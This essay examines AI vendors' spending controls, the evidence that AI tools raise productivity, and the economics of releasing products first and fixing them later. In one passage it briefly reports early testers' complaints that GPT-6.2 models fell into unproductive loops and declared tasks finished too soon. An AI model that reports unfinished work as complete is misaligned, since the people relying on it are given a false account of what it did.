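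Caps also have weaknesses. By default, OpenAI resets each user's limit at midnight UTC on the first day of the month, which is the Sunday in this example. An agent that kept retrying could then spend another $500 by 10 a.m., for a total of $1,000. OpenAI's and Google's caps also allow small overshoots, which would cost only a few dollars here. But a system that checked the limit only between tasks would do little to stop a single task that ran all weekend.

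With a cap on the whole workspace, one agent could also use up the company's budget on Saturday morning and leave colleagues without the advanced features they needed on Sunday. A limit on the agent's own user avoids this. If the agent had been doing useful work, the cap would have prevented 50 hours of it.

OpenAI Academy's *Set Credit Guardrails Before Your ChatGPT Edu Rollout* advises universities to begin with alerts because they "preserve access". This advice is reasonable for a chatbot whose users each spend a few dollars a week, but poor for agents that run unattended. It also suits OpenAI, which can earn more when use continues.

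Customers may struggle to tell which kind of protection they have. According to the flexible pricing page, advanced features pause when an Enterprise customer's credits run out, unless the owners allow further spending or buy more credits. But the limit on such spending is off by default, and OpenAI warns of "unwanted overage charges". The two statements may apply to different contracts, so customers would have to check their own.

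Anthropic and Google also offer both alerts and caps. On Anthropic's developer service, requests fail once a customer reaches its monthly spending limit. Google Cloud's ordinary budgets only send notifications by default, and its spend caps are a separate feature.

### Did spending limits arrive when pricing changed?

Vendors can argue that customers did not need spending limits under seat pricing. A company with 100 Copilot Business seats paid $1,900 a month however much its programmers used the product. The vendor bore the risk of heavy use and protected itself with rate limits.

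Agents made that arrangement expensive for vendors. When it announced token-based billing in April 2026, GitHub (2026) explained that a quick question and an autonomous coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same. GitHub had been absorbing much of the extra cost and called this "no longer sustainable". *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026) dates the announcement to 27 April, five weeks before the change took effect.

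Seat prices stayed the same, but each now included a fixed amount of credit. The company with 100 seats would still pay $1,900 and get $1,900 of credit, with extra credit for existing customers during the first three months. Once the credit ran out, the company had to pay more or stop. Before the change, programmers who used up their premium requests could continue with a cheaper model, but GitHub removed that option. The change therefore moved the risk of heavy use from GitHub to its customers.

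If the vendors' argument is right, spending limits should arrive at about the same time as metered prices.

| Price change | Date | First matching limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub charges for extra premium requests | 18 June 2025 | Account limit, $0 by default | None |
| Claude Code joins business plans, with paid extra use | 20 August 2025 | Caps for organisations and users | None |
| GitHub adopts token billing and shared credits | 1 June 2026 | Budgets for enterprises, departments and users | None |
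| ChatGPT Enterprise adopts shared credits | 4 June 2025 | Weekly limits by role | About 7 to 12 months |

The first three rows fit the argument well. GitHub let customers preview their bills in early May 2026, and by 1 June customers could set a budget for spending beyond their included credits (GitHub (2026)).

ChatGPT Enterprise fits this explanation less well. Seat pricing explains why OpenAI had no credit limits in 2023, but not why it let a customer's employees draw on a shared pool of credits for at least seven months before workspace owners could limit each person's use. In 2025, GitHub kept each user's allowance separate, so one person could not use up a colleague's. When it pooled the credits in 2026, it announced budgets for individual users at the same time, and OpenAI could have done the same. Until OpenAI added limits, its customers could restrict features by role, but this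 gave them only rough control over spending.

OpenAI's later timing was better. It introduced the group and individual limits on 18 June 2026 and planned to start charging credits for its workspace agents on 6 July (OpenAI). Those agents had been free since April, so administrators had 18 days to set the new limits before the agents could use credits. But Codex was already using the same credits.

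The argument also doesn't explain the delays in usage data, which customers need even at a flat price. A company with 1,000 Copilot Business seats was paying $228,000 a year. If a third of its programmers had stopped using Copilot, cancelling their seats would have saved $76,000 a year. Customers had good reason to want detailed usage figures as early as December 2022, but they didn't get them until April 2024.

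### Token leaderboards and exhausted budgets

In 2026 some employers wanted their staff to use more AI, while others were alarmed by the cost. The Information reported in April that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard ranking colleagues by the number of tokens they used. People began to call the pursuit of high token counts "tokenmaxxing". The Financial Times reported in May that Amazon employees were giving AI agents unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores. Amazon later withdrew its usage tracking.

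If managers watch token use and nobody checks the results, it is sensible for an employee to run a pointless task overnight, because it improves the employee's standing at the company's expense. At $50 an hour, running one for ten hours every weeknight would cost about $2,500 a week.

Other companies spent more than planned without any obvious gaming. Uber's chief technology officer said in the spring that the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026, after its engineers adopted Claude Code faster than expected. An exhausted budget may mean that the tool was useful and the forecast was too low. These reports come from a few large technology companies, so they don't show how common either problem was.

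The vendors' dashboards made rankings easier to produce. GitHub's 2024 figures covered organisations and teams of at least five people, which made it hard to single anyone out. The October 2025 version offered data on individual users. OpenAI added a leaderboard of Codex users to its administrators' console in May 2026 and one for groups in July.

Customers had asked for help with both goals. Zipline's co-founder, who wanted limits to keep spending predictable, also wanted analytics to "help find and train-up folks who haven't adopted Codex" (OpenAI). A manager can use the same list of names to encourage those who use Codex least or to question those who use it most. OpenAI suggested that the new data would help administrators tell valuable work from use that "may require closer review", but somebody has to look at the work as well as the credit total to do this.

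### Why usage figures do not measure benefit

To calculate the benefit of an AI product, a company needs to know what the work was worth and what the same people would have produced without AI. A usage dashboard records only cost and adoption. It could show identical figures for two programmers who each use $400 of credits in a month, even if one fixes a fault that had been driving customers away and the other generates code that a colleague later throws out.

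Usage is a reliable sign of benefit only when it is very low, since a product that nobody opens can't help anyone. Above that level, more use can mean that people find the product valuable, that it often fails and they have to retry, or that their manager tracks how much they use it.

GitHub described the limits of its data fairly in 2024, when it told customers to combine the figures with their own information about how they develop software. It made bolder claims for its 2025 dashboard, saying that it would help answer how well teams were using AI and that "High agent adoption signals a shift toward truly transformative coding". The dashboard reported active users, the models and languages they used, and lines of code added and deleted. None of these metrics shows whether the software got better or reached customers sooner.

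Lines of accepted code come closer to measuring output than tokens do, but a programmer who accepts 500 lines where 50 would do looks ten times as productive, and the company has to maintain the extra 450. Microsoft's estimate of hours assisted multiplies what people did with Copilot by assumed time savings from Microsoft's own research, so it rises with use even if a particular company saves no time.

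OpenAI asks employees about results in its surveys, but its June 2026 analytics only added detail about use and costs. OODA Loop's *OpenAI adds spend controls and usage analytics to ChatGPT Enterprise* reports that analysts cautioned that the tools still could not show how spending leads to business benefits.

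## Have AI developers shown that their products raise productivity?

AI developers have measured productivity more often than critics acknowledge. In a 2022 trial by GitHub and Microsoft, programmers who used Copilot finished a task in less than half the time of those who didn't. But the largest trials tested tools that are now several years old, and most measured one step of the work, such as writing code, rather than the effect on what customers received. In their launch announcements of autumn 2026, developers relied mainly on benchmark scores, impressive feats and praise from customers.

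The best-known independent trials come from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. In the first, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A second trial with newer tools suggested that AI sped programmers up, but so many refused to work without it that METR considers the result unreliable.

### What the launch announcements contained

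OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published a post for business customers the following week. The post, *GPT‑6 Astra*, includes ten customer quotations, two accounts of work by OpenAI's own staff and two benchmarks with figures, but no comparison with people doing the same work without AI.

In one of the staff accounts, developers and marketers used the model to turn three hours of footage into a video that got more than 550,000 views in four days. The view count doesn't show how much editing time they saved. In the other, more precise account, engineers found a memory problem that was slowing down Codex in a test environment, and their fix cut the delay in each exchange to a twenty-fifth of what it had been. This properly measures the change in the software, but a buyer would also want to know how long the engineers would have taken to find the problem without the model.

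Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with five achievements from pre-release testing. The models helped with software migrations that Anthropic's engineers considered infeasible without them, designed three electronic devices, solved two open problems about black holes, made progress on robotics tests and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step.

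Such demonstrations can be strong evidence of ability. A human-led project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem began in 2024 with five years of funding, so 30 hours is remarkable. But Anthropic chose which achievements to announce, and few customers need such a proof. An accountant or a web developer can't tell from it how much time the model would save them.

Google came closest to measuring ordinary work. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) lists seven results from the company's own engineering. Software engineers who used the model increased "agentic code submissions" by more than 35% and reduced rollbacks, in which a team withdraws a faulty change, by nearly a third. The drop in rollbacks is useful because it concerns quality. But more code from agents does not necessarily mean more code in total. If agents wrote 20 of a team's 100 changes before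 and 27 of 100 afterwards, their submissions would have risen by 35% with no increase in the total.

The comparison behind each claim matters more than the number of claims.

| Model | Claim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | Delay in Codex cut to a twenty-fifth | The same software before a fix |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November) | 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work | GPT-6 Astra |
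| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November) | Fermat's Last Theorem formalised in 30 hours | None stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Output up to 30% faster | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October) | Over 35% more code submissions by agents | No control group stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Months of work on Chrome's code done in weeks | An estimate of the usual time |

Comparisons between models help a company that has decided to buy AI choose a supplier. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives several, including a score 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* tells customers that they can "get more done within your usage limits", a claim about how much AI work a subscription buys that doesn't address how much more the customer's staff would produce.

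Some benchmark leads may also be partly due to chance. Anthropic's product page for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 9 points on this test. If OpenAI's scores had the same standard errors and were independent of each other, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 5 to 7 points, and a 9-point gain would not be statistically significant by the usual threshold. OpenAI may have run more trials, which would reduce the error.

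High scores may not carry over to daily use either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the main launch post for the September model, reports 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and full marks on a test of exploiting software flaws. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of the GPT-6.2 models complained of unproductive loops and of the models declaring tasks finished too soon. OpenAI believes that some of these testers did not get last-minute improvements.

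According to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026), the start-up Basis, a customer that makes AI for accountants, found that its average time for long accounting tasks fell by 50% with GPT-6.2 Astra, and by up to 73% for the most complex ones. Buyers need more figures like these, but they also need to know whether the comparison is with an older AI model or with an accountant.

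### Google's edited video

A demonstration can mislead even when the model produced every answer in it. On 6 December 2023, Google introduced its first Gemini model with a six-minute video in which the model seemed to watch a person's hands and immediately reply aloud. It identified a drawing of a duck, followed a ball hidden under cups and recognised a game of rock, paper, scissors. The next day, Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it had made the video by giving the model still images and written prompts.

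According to Google's own article for developers, Google helped the model recognize the game of rock, paper, scissors. It gave the model still images of all three hand positions together and asked, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." In the video, the person makes the gestures without speaking. A note under the video disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but did not mention the still images or the hint.

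Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that Google had made the video to inspire developers. The model could recognise the game from photographs, which was impressive at the time. But a business using the video to plan a product that watches live footage would have overestimated what it could build. In a well-run trial, the researchers decide on the task and what help is allowed before anyone starts, and they report both.

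### Trials that vendors ran

Besides giving demonstrations, AI vendors have run or helped to run a series of experiments on productivity. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 professional programmers through a freelancing site and gave GitHub Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Among the 35 people in each group who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took.

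The team behind the Copilot trial included staff from GitHub and Microsoft. The measured speed-up was large but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. The task also suited Copilot, because programmers have written thousands of similar web servers and the participants started from scratch. They didn't have to understand old code, agree a design with colleagues or wait for a review. The trial showed that Copilot could greatly speed up one common exercise.

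*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined experiments on 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to randomly chosen staff. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting), and less experienced developers gained more.

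Even with nearly 5,000 people, the confidence interval for the effect ran from about 6% to 46%. Developers differ greatly in how many changes they make, and the same person's count varies from week to week, so a modest effect is hard to distinguish from noise. The experiments also did not measure the value of each change, though a pull request may fix a spelling mistake or rebuild a payment system.

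Google tested its own AI features on 96 of its engineers. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated that the features reduced the time engineers took to complete a realistic company task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

Microsoft researchers also helped run one of the largest trials outside programming. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave Microsoft's office AI to some of 7,137 workers at 66 companies. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers did not detect any change in the amount or kind of work people did, so a company might value the time saved but couldn't count it as extra output.

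Anthropic has published a trial with an unfavourable result, which suggests that it is not interested only in favourable evidence. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who had worked without the assistant.

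These trials show that vendors do sometimes measure productivity, but they are much less useful to someone buying an AI agent in late 2026. This is because the tools in the earlier trials mostly suggested the next few lines of code or drafted an email, while today's agents can work alone for hours. Agents could produce much larger gains, but people could also lose much more time checking or undoing their work.

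### What vendors report about their own staff

Anthropic's most detailed account of productivity with agents comes from its own employees. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and published the results that December in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Respondents said they used Claude for about 60% of their work and estimated that it raised their productivity by 50%. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. Anthropic also interviewed 53 people and examined records of how staff used Claude Code.

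The survey captured a benefit that a trial of fixed tasks would miss. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as building small tools to save time later, would not have been done otherwise. No one can calculate the hours saved on this work, because without Claude staff would not have spent any time on it. The work is probably also worth less per hour than what they would have done anyway, since otherwise they would have found time for it before.

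These employees build Claude, have a stake in its success and know how to use it better than most customers. They also had to estimate from memory how productive they had been a year earlier. Even if they answered honestly, Anthropic's figures may be a poor guide to how much Claude would raise productivity at, for example, an insurance company.

OpenAI has moved from asking staff about AI to counting the tasks its agents complete. In early September 2026, it described how AI was speeding up its research, on the same weekend that its chief scientist called for the industry to slow down (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The company therefore had reasons beyond advertising to publish such evidence. In November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October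 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, so the overall success rate depends on which tasks researchers give them. If researchers learned between March and October which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, part of the rise in the overall rate would reflect better delegation. If they assigned harder tasks instead, the rise would understate how much the agents had improved.

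The success rate also leaves out the time people spend describing tasks and checking results. For example, a researcher might give an agent ten tasks that would each take three hours, and spend half an hour per task instructing it and checking its work.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 23% | 46% |
| Work completed by the agent | 6.9 hours | 13.8 hours |
| Time spent instructing and checking | 5 hours | 5 hours |
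| Net time saved | 1.9 hours | 8.8 hours |

In this example, doubling the success rate would more than quadruple the time saved. But if each task needed an hour and a half of instruction and checking, the researcher would lose more than an hour overall, even in October. We can't tell from OpenAI's figure which case applies. The median researcher also used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, although it costs OpenAI less to serve its own staff.

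### Felt speed and measured speed

People may not be able to judge their own speed, so surveys of time saved may be unreliable. The best-known evidence of this is METR's first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large, established software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether AI was allowed. When it was, most used Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

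| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown was probably real but may have been small. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, forecasting nearly 40% less time.

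Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted less than half of what the AI generated. Waiting and reading may feel easier than writing code, which might explain why a longer task can seem shorter.

The trial was a hard test for AI because the programmers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had strict, partly unwritten standards. The tools were also much weaker than those of late 2026. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed now, but nothing suggests that people have since become better at estimating their own speed.

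People can underestimate the benefit of AI as well as overestimate it. In the Copilot trial of 2022, participants guessed that the tool had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured effect. A buyer therefore can't correct a vendor's survey by subtracting a fixed percentage. This includes the surveys in ChatGPT Enterprise and Anthropic's survey of its staff.

### Which output should a company count?

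Two studies from 2026 show how much the answer depends on the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise.

The share of changes that were reversed stayed stable, which is reassuring because careless work should have raised it. But if that share were 2%, a developer who made 200 changes instead of 100 would still cause four reversals instead of two. The company had told developers to produce more, which gave them a reason to split one large change into two small ones. Changes that were merely unnecessary wouldn't need to be reversed. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the instruction to produce more.

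Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Demirer had also worked on the 2022 Copilot trial and the experiments at three companies, so the gap is hard to attribute to bias against AI.

A gap of this size can arise even if no code is wasted. Suppose a team needs 100 hours for each release and spends 36 of them writing code. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours become about 13. The other 64 hours, spent on planning, testing, reviewing and talking to customers, stay the same. The team now needs 77 hours per release and can make 30% more releases. To gain much more, it would have to speed up the other work too.

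| Study | What the researchers counted | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Time to write a web server | 56% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests | 26% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Time to finish tasks on established projects | 19% more |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests | About 100% more |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Coding activity | Up to 180% more |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Software releases | 30% more |

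The studies in the table also used different tools and participants, so the choice of measure doesn't explain all the variation. The last two rows are the exception because they come from the same study. A vendor could truthfully advertise either of those two figures. The 30% is more relevant to most buyers, because customers use released software and never see the activity behind it. Even 30% may overstate the benefit, since releases that nobody downloads are worth little.

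### Trials outside programming

Writing was one of the first kinds of work in which researchers found clear productivity gains. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and sensitive emails. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. However, the tasks needed little knowledge of a particular company, and the need for such knowledge often makes this kind of writing slow.

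AI can also make people worse at tasks it handles badly. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and did better work. On a business problem designed to be beyond GPT-4, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Newer models could probably solve that problem, but consultants may still struggle to tell when to trust AI on harder ones.

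OpenAI helped run a large study in medicine, where accuracy matters more than speed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics of Penda Health, a Nairobi company. Some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not clearly differ between the two groups, so, as with software, the benefit was clearer in the work than in its final result.

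In the British government's tests of Microsoft 365 Copilot, surveys again gave more favourable results than observation. In late 2024, the Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot at about the same time and also observed some staff at work. Those staff wrote emails and summaries faster and better with Copilot, but analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it observed only a small sample and may have missed a modest gain.

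### Why trials have become harder to run

METR began its second trial in August 2025, with 10 programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR again chose at random whether they could use AI for each task.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
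| New programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

By these estimates, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take a returning programmer 82 minutes with it and a new programmer 96. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group. Still, the returning group went from a measured slowdown in early 2025 to a probable speedup.

METR believes the true gains were probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

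Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 20 hours to 12.5, a saving of 38%. If the programmer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up from a trial, the remaining seven take 14 hours by hand and 11 with AI. Even with every time recorded correctly, the trial would measure a saving of only 21%.

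Unfinished tasks could bias the result in the same direction. Some programmers were less likely to complete a task when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of these tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks, the average time without AI includes only the easier ones, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

The argument depends on programmers knowing where AI helps them, and in the first trial they misjudged the size of the benefit by almost 40 percentage points. Their refusals prove that they like working with AI and expect it to save time, but not that it does. Even if they misjudge the size of the benefit, the bias exists as long as AI tends to save more time than usual on the tasks they held back, which seems likely.

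Lower pay may explain some of the refusals. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second, and acknowledges that the lower rate probably discouraged people. Higher pay would bring some of them back but also make a large trial expensive. At $150 an hour, 800 tasks of two hours each would cost $240,000 in pay alone.

Agents also make it hard to define how long a task takes, because a programmer may work on something else while an agent runs. If the agent runs for an hour and the programmer spends another ten minutes on instructions and checks, the task takes ten minutes of labour but 70 minutes to finish. The first figure matters more for labour costs, and the second for a customer waiting for a repair. Some participants also said that they chose different tasks when they had agents, or wrote more tests and documentation, so the two halves of the trial did not always produce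 the same thing.

Ordinary business events can also ruin a trial. Accenture abandoned one of its Copilot experiments after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Even a trial that goes smoothly may be out of date by the time its results appear. METR published its update about six months after it began the second experiment, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in eleven weeks in autumn 2026.

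METR is considering several alternatives, each with drawbacks. Shorter and better-paid experiments should reduce refusals, but they would miss benefits and problems that take months to appear. If researchers set the tasks, participants can't hold any back, but the tasks may not resemble their normal work. Assigning each person to use AI either for every task or for none would remove the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

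Unlike METR, vendors and their customers control who gets a new product first. A company could choose at random which teams receive a new agent this month and which receive it three months later, much as employers did with Copilot in 2022 and 2023. Nobody would have to give up a tool they already depend on, so few people would have a reason to refuse. The trial would measure the gain over the tools staff already have, which is what a company that already uses AI would be paying for, rather than the gain over working without AI.

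## Why would a vendor release first and add controls later?

Leaving out a safety control can be profitable. A vendor that launches a month sooner gets another month of revenue, and if the product causes harm, most of that harm may fall on other people. Economists and security researchers worked out this reasoning for ordinary software long before ChatGPT, and parts of it fit AI products well. It helps explain why controls for parents and bystanders came later than controls for paying businesses. It fits less well where users can easily switch chatbots, or where a fault lies in the model itself, which is harder to repair than ordinary code. Some delays also have causes other than bad incentives.

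### Why shipping first can be rational

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause insecure software at least as much as technical difficulty does. He began with the economics of networks. Many software products, like phones, become more useful as more people adopt them. Software also costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so a vendor that gets ahead can supply the rest of the market cheaply. And once customers have learned a product, stored their files in it and bought other programs that work with it, switching to another is expensive.

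Each of these effects favours whoever is already ahead, so such markets often end up with one dominant firm. If one of two companies with similar products spends an extra six months on security, its rival can use that time to sign up users, who attract others, and all of them become hard to win back. The careful company may lose even if its product is better. Its rival can add security later, paid for by customers who can no longer easily leave. Anderson thought it "perfectly rational" in such markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", whereas critics of Microsoft blamed Bill Gates's character for the company's habit of releasing unfinished software.

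A platform also needs outside developers, whose programs attract users, and mandatory security makes their work harder. Anderson used this to explain why Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little security, and why application developers could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT. The same incentive may have contributed to OpenAI's decision in March 2023 to stop reviewing developers' applications before launch, although the company attributed the change to better automated monitoring.

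Vendors sometimes build a feature and then withhold it from customers on cheaper plans, which is common in software. Microsoft did this with its detailed email logs. Anderson compares this pricing with a railway practice that the French economist Jules Dupuit described in 1849. Some companies left third-class carriages without roofs, although a roof cost little, so that passengers who could afford second class would pay for it. This kind of pricing explains why a control costs extra, but not why a vendor hasn't built it.

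### Why buyers may not pay for safety they cannot see

Anderson also used a well-known example about used cars. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, but only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either would offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse that price, so only bad cars come up for sale. Buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000, and nobody sells a good car, even though buyers would have paid much more for one they could recognise.

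*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that trade can stop altogether when buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. To put its example in dollars, suppose owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of $1,000, owners sell only the cars they value at less than that, which are worth $500 to them on average. Those cars are worth an average of $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners withdraw more of the better cars, and the rest are worth only about $560 on average to buyers. The same problem occurs at every lower price, so no one sells a car, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

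The same thing could happen with AI agents. A vendor that spends an extra $10 a month per user on testing and safeguards has to recover that money. If buyers can't tell its agent from a carelessly built one, many will choose the cheaper product. Buyers have little information to judge by, since most developers in the 2025 AI Agent Index published no results from their own safety tests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic models with a similar result, in which vendors fall further below the best level of care when customers can see less of a product's safety.

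Akerlof noted that people who can judge and guarantee quality can profit by doing so. Outside testers could do this for AI, but they need to be independent of the vendors. Anderson warned that vendors who pay for their own evaluations will look for the most lenient evaluator.

Vendors may release a product without a control because the people it would protect often aren't the customers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against someone else. By the same logic, few subscribers to X would have paid extra for a filter that protected strangers in photographs from Grok. ChatGPT may have lacked parental controls for a similar reason, since the parent often wasn't the customer. Hidden quality can't explain their absence, because a parent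 could see that they were missing as easily as a company can check for an administrators' console before it signs a contract. ChatGPT Enterprise launched with such a console.

### The economics of fixing it later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models this strategy mathematically. In the model, a software vendor chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Waiting gives the vendor time to remove bugs but delays sales. A fix costs about the same to write however many customers receive it, so a vendor with a larger market has more reason to release earlier, with more bugs.

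The table illustrates this with invented figures. Releasing a month early earns $50 per customer but leaves a fault to repair later. The software company can write one fix for $1m, while the carmaker has to spend $100 on every car.

| Customers | Gain from releasing a month early | Cost of repairing the software | Cost of repairing the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $1m | $1m |
| 1 million | $50m | $1m | $100m |

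With 10,000 customers, both companies should wait. With a million, the software company would gain $49m by releasing early, while the carmaker would still lose money. Arora and colleagues found that market size affects quality for software but not for physical goods. They also found that a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a comparable maker of physical goods does, but spends more on support afterwards.

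Their most surprising result is that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Market size explains this. A monopolist keeps its price high and so sells to fewer customers than would be ideal, which gives it less to gain from an early release. Society would be better off with a buggier product sooner and repairs afterwards, so an early, unfinished release is not always a mistake.

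An earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), adds a competitor. The firm with the more valuable product then releases it sooner than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can start using it earlier and the firm invests more in repairs. If this is right, a product with many bugs at launch isn't necessarily the worse product. The 2003 version also found that firms that invest more in rep
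air release earlier, because a firm that is good at fixing its product can launch it sooner.

These models describe software that customers run on their own computers, whereas most chatbots run on the vendor's. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) extended the analysis to online software. It found that an online vendor does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them than a vendor of customer-run software, even though the online vendor bears more of the cost of defects. It also found that the online vendor may leave fewer defects than would be ideal for society, which is another reason not to assume that every remaining defect is a failure.

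Repairs to online software are also easy for customers, who don't have to install anything. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* finds that repair after release can benefit society if it is cheap for customers or for the vendor. Repairs to AI services are usually cheap for customers, but the vendor's cost depends on what needs repairing.

### When is early release good for the vendor but bad for society?

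A vendor's interests can differ from everyone else's. In this example, again with invented figures, each month of earlier release earns the vendor $10m and causes $15m of harm. The vendor bears a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits, refunds and damage to its reputation. Its monthly gain in millions of dollars is therefore 10 − 15*s*, so releasing early pays as long as *s* is below two thirds. A vendor that bears 20% of the harm gains $7m a month, while one that bears 80% loses $2m.

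Society's gain also includes the benefit to users beyond what they pay. The table compares monthly benefits of $2m and $8m.

| Benefit to users | Society's monthly gain or loss | If the vendor bears 20% of the harm | If the vendor bears 80% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 10 + 2 − 15 = −$3m | It releases early and society loses $3m | It waits, which is best for society |
| $8m | 10 + 8 − 15 = +$3m | It releases early, which is best for society | It waits and society misses out on $3m |

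The vendor makes the same choice in both rows because it receives none of the users' extra benefit. If it bears little of the harm, it may release a product that society would rather it held back. If it bears most of the harm, it may hold back a product that would do more good than harm.

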